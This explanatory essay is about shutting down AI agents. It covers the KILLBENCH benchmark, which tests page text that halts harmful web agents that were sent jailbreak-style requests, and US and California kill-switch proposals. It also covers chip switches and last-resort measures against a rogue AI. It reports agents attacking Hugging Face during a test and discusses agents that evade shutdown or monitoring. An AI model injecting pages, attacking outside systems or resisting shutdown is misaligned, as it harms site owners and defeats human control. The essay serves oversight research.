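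Many companies haven't tested whether they can stop an agent. In a Kiteworks survey reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells security software, so it benefits from an alarming result, and the survey doesn't show how many of the untested shutdown methods would fail.

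### Stopping an agent that belongs to someone else

A website's owner may want to stop an agent that is harvesting personal data from the site. The owner can't access the harness or the model, but the agent reads the site's pages, so text on a page might get it to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test whether this works.

Lee and colleagues gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. The requests used ten known methods of getting around a model's refusals. The researchers put text meant to stop the agent on the second page it visited, then recorded whether it halted at once, halted later or finished the task. They tested four ordinary commercial or freely available models and an "uncensored" one whose makers had removed its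 tendency to refuse.

Some agents refused before reaching the text, so the main measure leaves them out:

halt rate = share halted at once by the text / (1 − share that refused beforehand)

If 40 agents out of 100 refuse unprompted and the text halts 30 of the other 60, the halt rate is 50%. Lee and colleagues also ran 250 harmless tasks with the text in place, using only OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Text on the page | Average halt rate on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
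|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 78.7% |
| A handwritten command to halt | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A warning that cites computer-crime laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters found by optimisation | 3.7% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard, a text selected by machine learning | 47.1% | 22.0% |

The highest halt rate was 98%, for AutoGuard against an agent that used the model Grok-4.3 and could see images. The average for each model was much lower, ranging from 46% for GPT-5.2 to 9% for Gemma 4. When the agent's instructions already included an order to ignore such texts, the halt rate fell to 16% for AutoGuard and 8% for the handwritten command. Anyone who deliberately deploys a harmful agent can add that order.

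The false stops are a bigger problem. The handwritten command halted almost every harmless agent, so anyone who can post a comment on a page might be able to use one to stop other people's agents. Wi-Fi's old disconnect message had the same fault, because the receiver disconnected without checking who had sent it. AutoGuard did better because it tries to convince the model that its task is improper, but it still reduced the harmless agents' successes by nearly three quarters.

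These halt rates are probably higher than they would be on a real website. Every agent that got far enough in the tests saw the text, but a real one might never open the page containing it. Each result also comes from a single run, and Lee and colleagues recorded whether an agent halted but not whether it had done any harm. They suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment pages, and eventually replacing it with an authenticated channel through which site owners can state what agents may do. Blocking an agent's connection or revoking its account is more reliable when either is possible.

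### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, 2026), they cite the Hugging Face attack and say that the Department of Commerce had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models.

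The text that Lieu published, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), tells the Secretary of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Companies covered by the bill would have to be able to

- stop inference,
- end users' access to the model,
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version. Companies would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

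The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. Our invoice company wouldn't be covered, because it uses its agents only for its own work. The Secretary must consider how developers release their weights, but the bill doesn't define "shut down" for copies that other people hold.

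Only the Secretary may issue a government order to stop, and only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. That includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also includes interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The loss-of-control category is broad enough to allow an order before anyone is hurt.

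However, the definition excludes incidents that occur within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the test environment, but the sponsors should settle this in the bill's text, since the attack was one of their reasons for proposing it.

A company that breaks the rules could pay up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it disobeys an order. For a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, 25 days of disobedience could cost a year's revenue from the system. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, so a mistaken order could easily last a week. The company could also go to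 a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The bill doesn't protect the switch from misuse. It doesn't require companies to authenticate stop orders, have a second person approve them or keep the stop keys away from ordinary staff. It also doesn't specify how a company should check that an order came from the Secretary. The department could add such safeguards in its rules or in the voluntary standards it would have to publish, but the bill doesn't require it to.

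The bill also requires no drills. The department would check compliance only after an order. If a technical defect made the switch fail, the company wouldn't have broken the law as long as it fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That may be fair to a company that finds the defect in a test, but it gives companies little reason to look for defects before an emergency. European trading firms, by contrast, must stress-test their kill functions every year.

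The bill hasn't advanced far. The Indian Express (2026) described it as stalled on 20 September.

### The Senate bill and California's order

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but the developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay.

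Paul's example is a fair objection to a vague mandate. Lieu's thresholds would exempt most makers of prescription software from building a switch, but their products might still fail if someone shut down the model they relied on.

Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, ITPro reports. Everett and Gold (2026) had already judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress was very unlikely to act on AI before the November elections.

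California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revives the idea but doesn't yet require anyone to build a kill switch. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

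The order asks them to consider a kill switch, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). That would fill the largest gap in the federal bill. Verifiers would still have to decide what counts as a successful stop. They could use the measurements from the payment-service drill, including when the last action occurred and how many agents came back.

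### Feasibility, false stops and the holder of the button

Many critics say that a kill switch for AI can't work. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, on laptops and in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it". Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compared the idea to shutting down the whole internet.

They are right about AI in general, but the bills require less. Providers already suspend individual accounts, and they can stop answering requests to their own models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can do this in an emergency. A requirement limited to each company's own systems looks feasible. A shutdown would cut many harmful agents off from their model for a time, but it couldn't stop an agent that switched to another provider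 or used downloaded weights.

The objection about false stops is harder to answer. Barlet warns that workflows could fail overnight if someone suddenly withdrew a model. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, adds that a shutdown could remove AI systems that defend against cyberattacks, and that the law might make foreign models more attractive. The milder measures in Lieu's bill reduce the risks to workflows and cyber defense, since suspending one account does not affect other customers. An attacker who gained control of the provider's full shutdown command could still disable every business that had no alternative.

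It isn't obvious who should have the power to shut down an AI system. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that someone who needs to stop a system probably has to act quickly and be fairly sure that it is necessary, which is easier for the company running it than for a government official. But he doubts that a company would shut its system down if it weren't liable for the damage caused by leaving it on.

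Suppose a provider sees a 20% chance that one of its agents is about to do $200 million of damage to other people, and shutting down the data centre would cost the provider $10 million. The expected damage is $40 million, so the provider ought to shut it down. But if the provider expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $4 million, and it saves money by waiting. Shutting down would be cheaper for the provider only if it expected to pay for more than a quarter of the damage.

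Lieu's bill lets the government overrule a company that delays a shutdown, but doesn't make the company liable to the victims. Kennedy's approach leaves the decision with the people who know the system best, but who also lose money by stopping it. Combining the two seems better than using either alone. Companies could have a duty to stop under stated conditions and be liable if they didn't, and the government could order a shutdown if a company refused.

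### Remote shutdown in AI chips

A switch built into AI chips could stop a model even if its operator objected. The best-known dispute over such switches began with export controls. In 2025 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require certain exported AI chips to include location verification. Chinese regulators had also questioned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, about possible backdoors.

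Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's control and a gift to hackers. Supporters of such switches compare them to the remote lock on a stolen phone. Reber rejected the comparison because a phone's owner controls the lock and can choose not to use it.

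He is right that the difference in control matters, and a single stolen key could have very wide effects if it worked on every chip of one kind. But his argument doesn't apply to everything Congress was considering, because verifying a chip's location doesn't require the power to turn it off. Designers could reduce the danger by requiring several key holders to approve a shutdown, or by limiting how many chips anyone could disable in a day.

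Another proposal is a chip that works only while it has a current licence, which is a lease built into hardware. An attacker could stop a data centre by blocking the licence server until the licences expired, so the licences would have to last for weeks, which would make them far too slow for an emergency. The Indian Express adds that new chip designs could take years, and chips already in use might not have the feature.

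Nvidia accepts some hardware controls. In September 2026 it launched Sentry, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection that monitors agents and quarantines those that go outside their boundaries. This is consistent with Reber's position if the owner of the machines controls the quarantine. A switch the owner controls is less dangerous to the owner than one someone else controls, but it doesn't help when the owner wants the agent to keep running.

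### Global measures against a rogue AI

If copies of a harmful AI system had spread to machines around the world, no single company could stop it. In his RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer examined three last resorts. Governments could shut down the internet, release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one, or set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He concluded that these measures might not work and would carry very serious risks.

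Shutting down the whole internet wouldn't be enough to stop every copy, although Nguyen told USA Today that it is the only way to guarantee that a kill switch works. A harness that runs on the same machine as its model can keep working without a connection, although it could no longer act on distant systems. The internet also has no single operator who could order a shutdown, and a shutdown would cut off the people trying to find and remove the copies, much as Facebook's engineers lost their tools in 2021. Once connections were restored, any remaining copies could start spreading again.

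A program that hunted the rogue AI would have to spread to other people's machines and survive attempts to remove it. Its makers would need a reliable way to stop that program too.

Stopping an agent early is much easier. Vermeer told USA Today that while the agent is in one building or data centre, stopping it "could be trivially easy", because someone can cut the power or the internet connection. This works only while the operator knows which building the agent is in.
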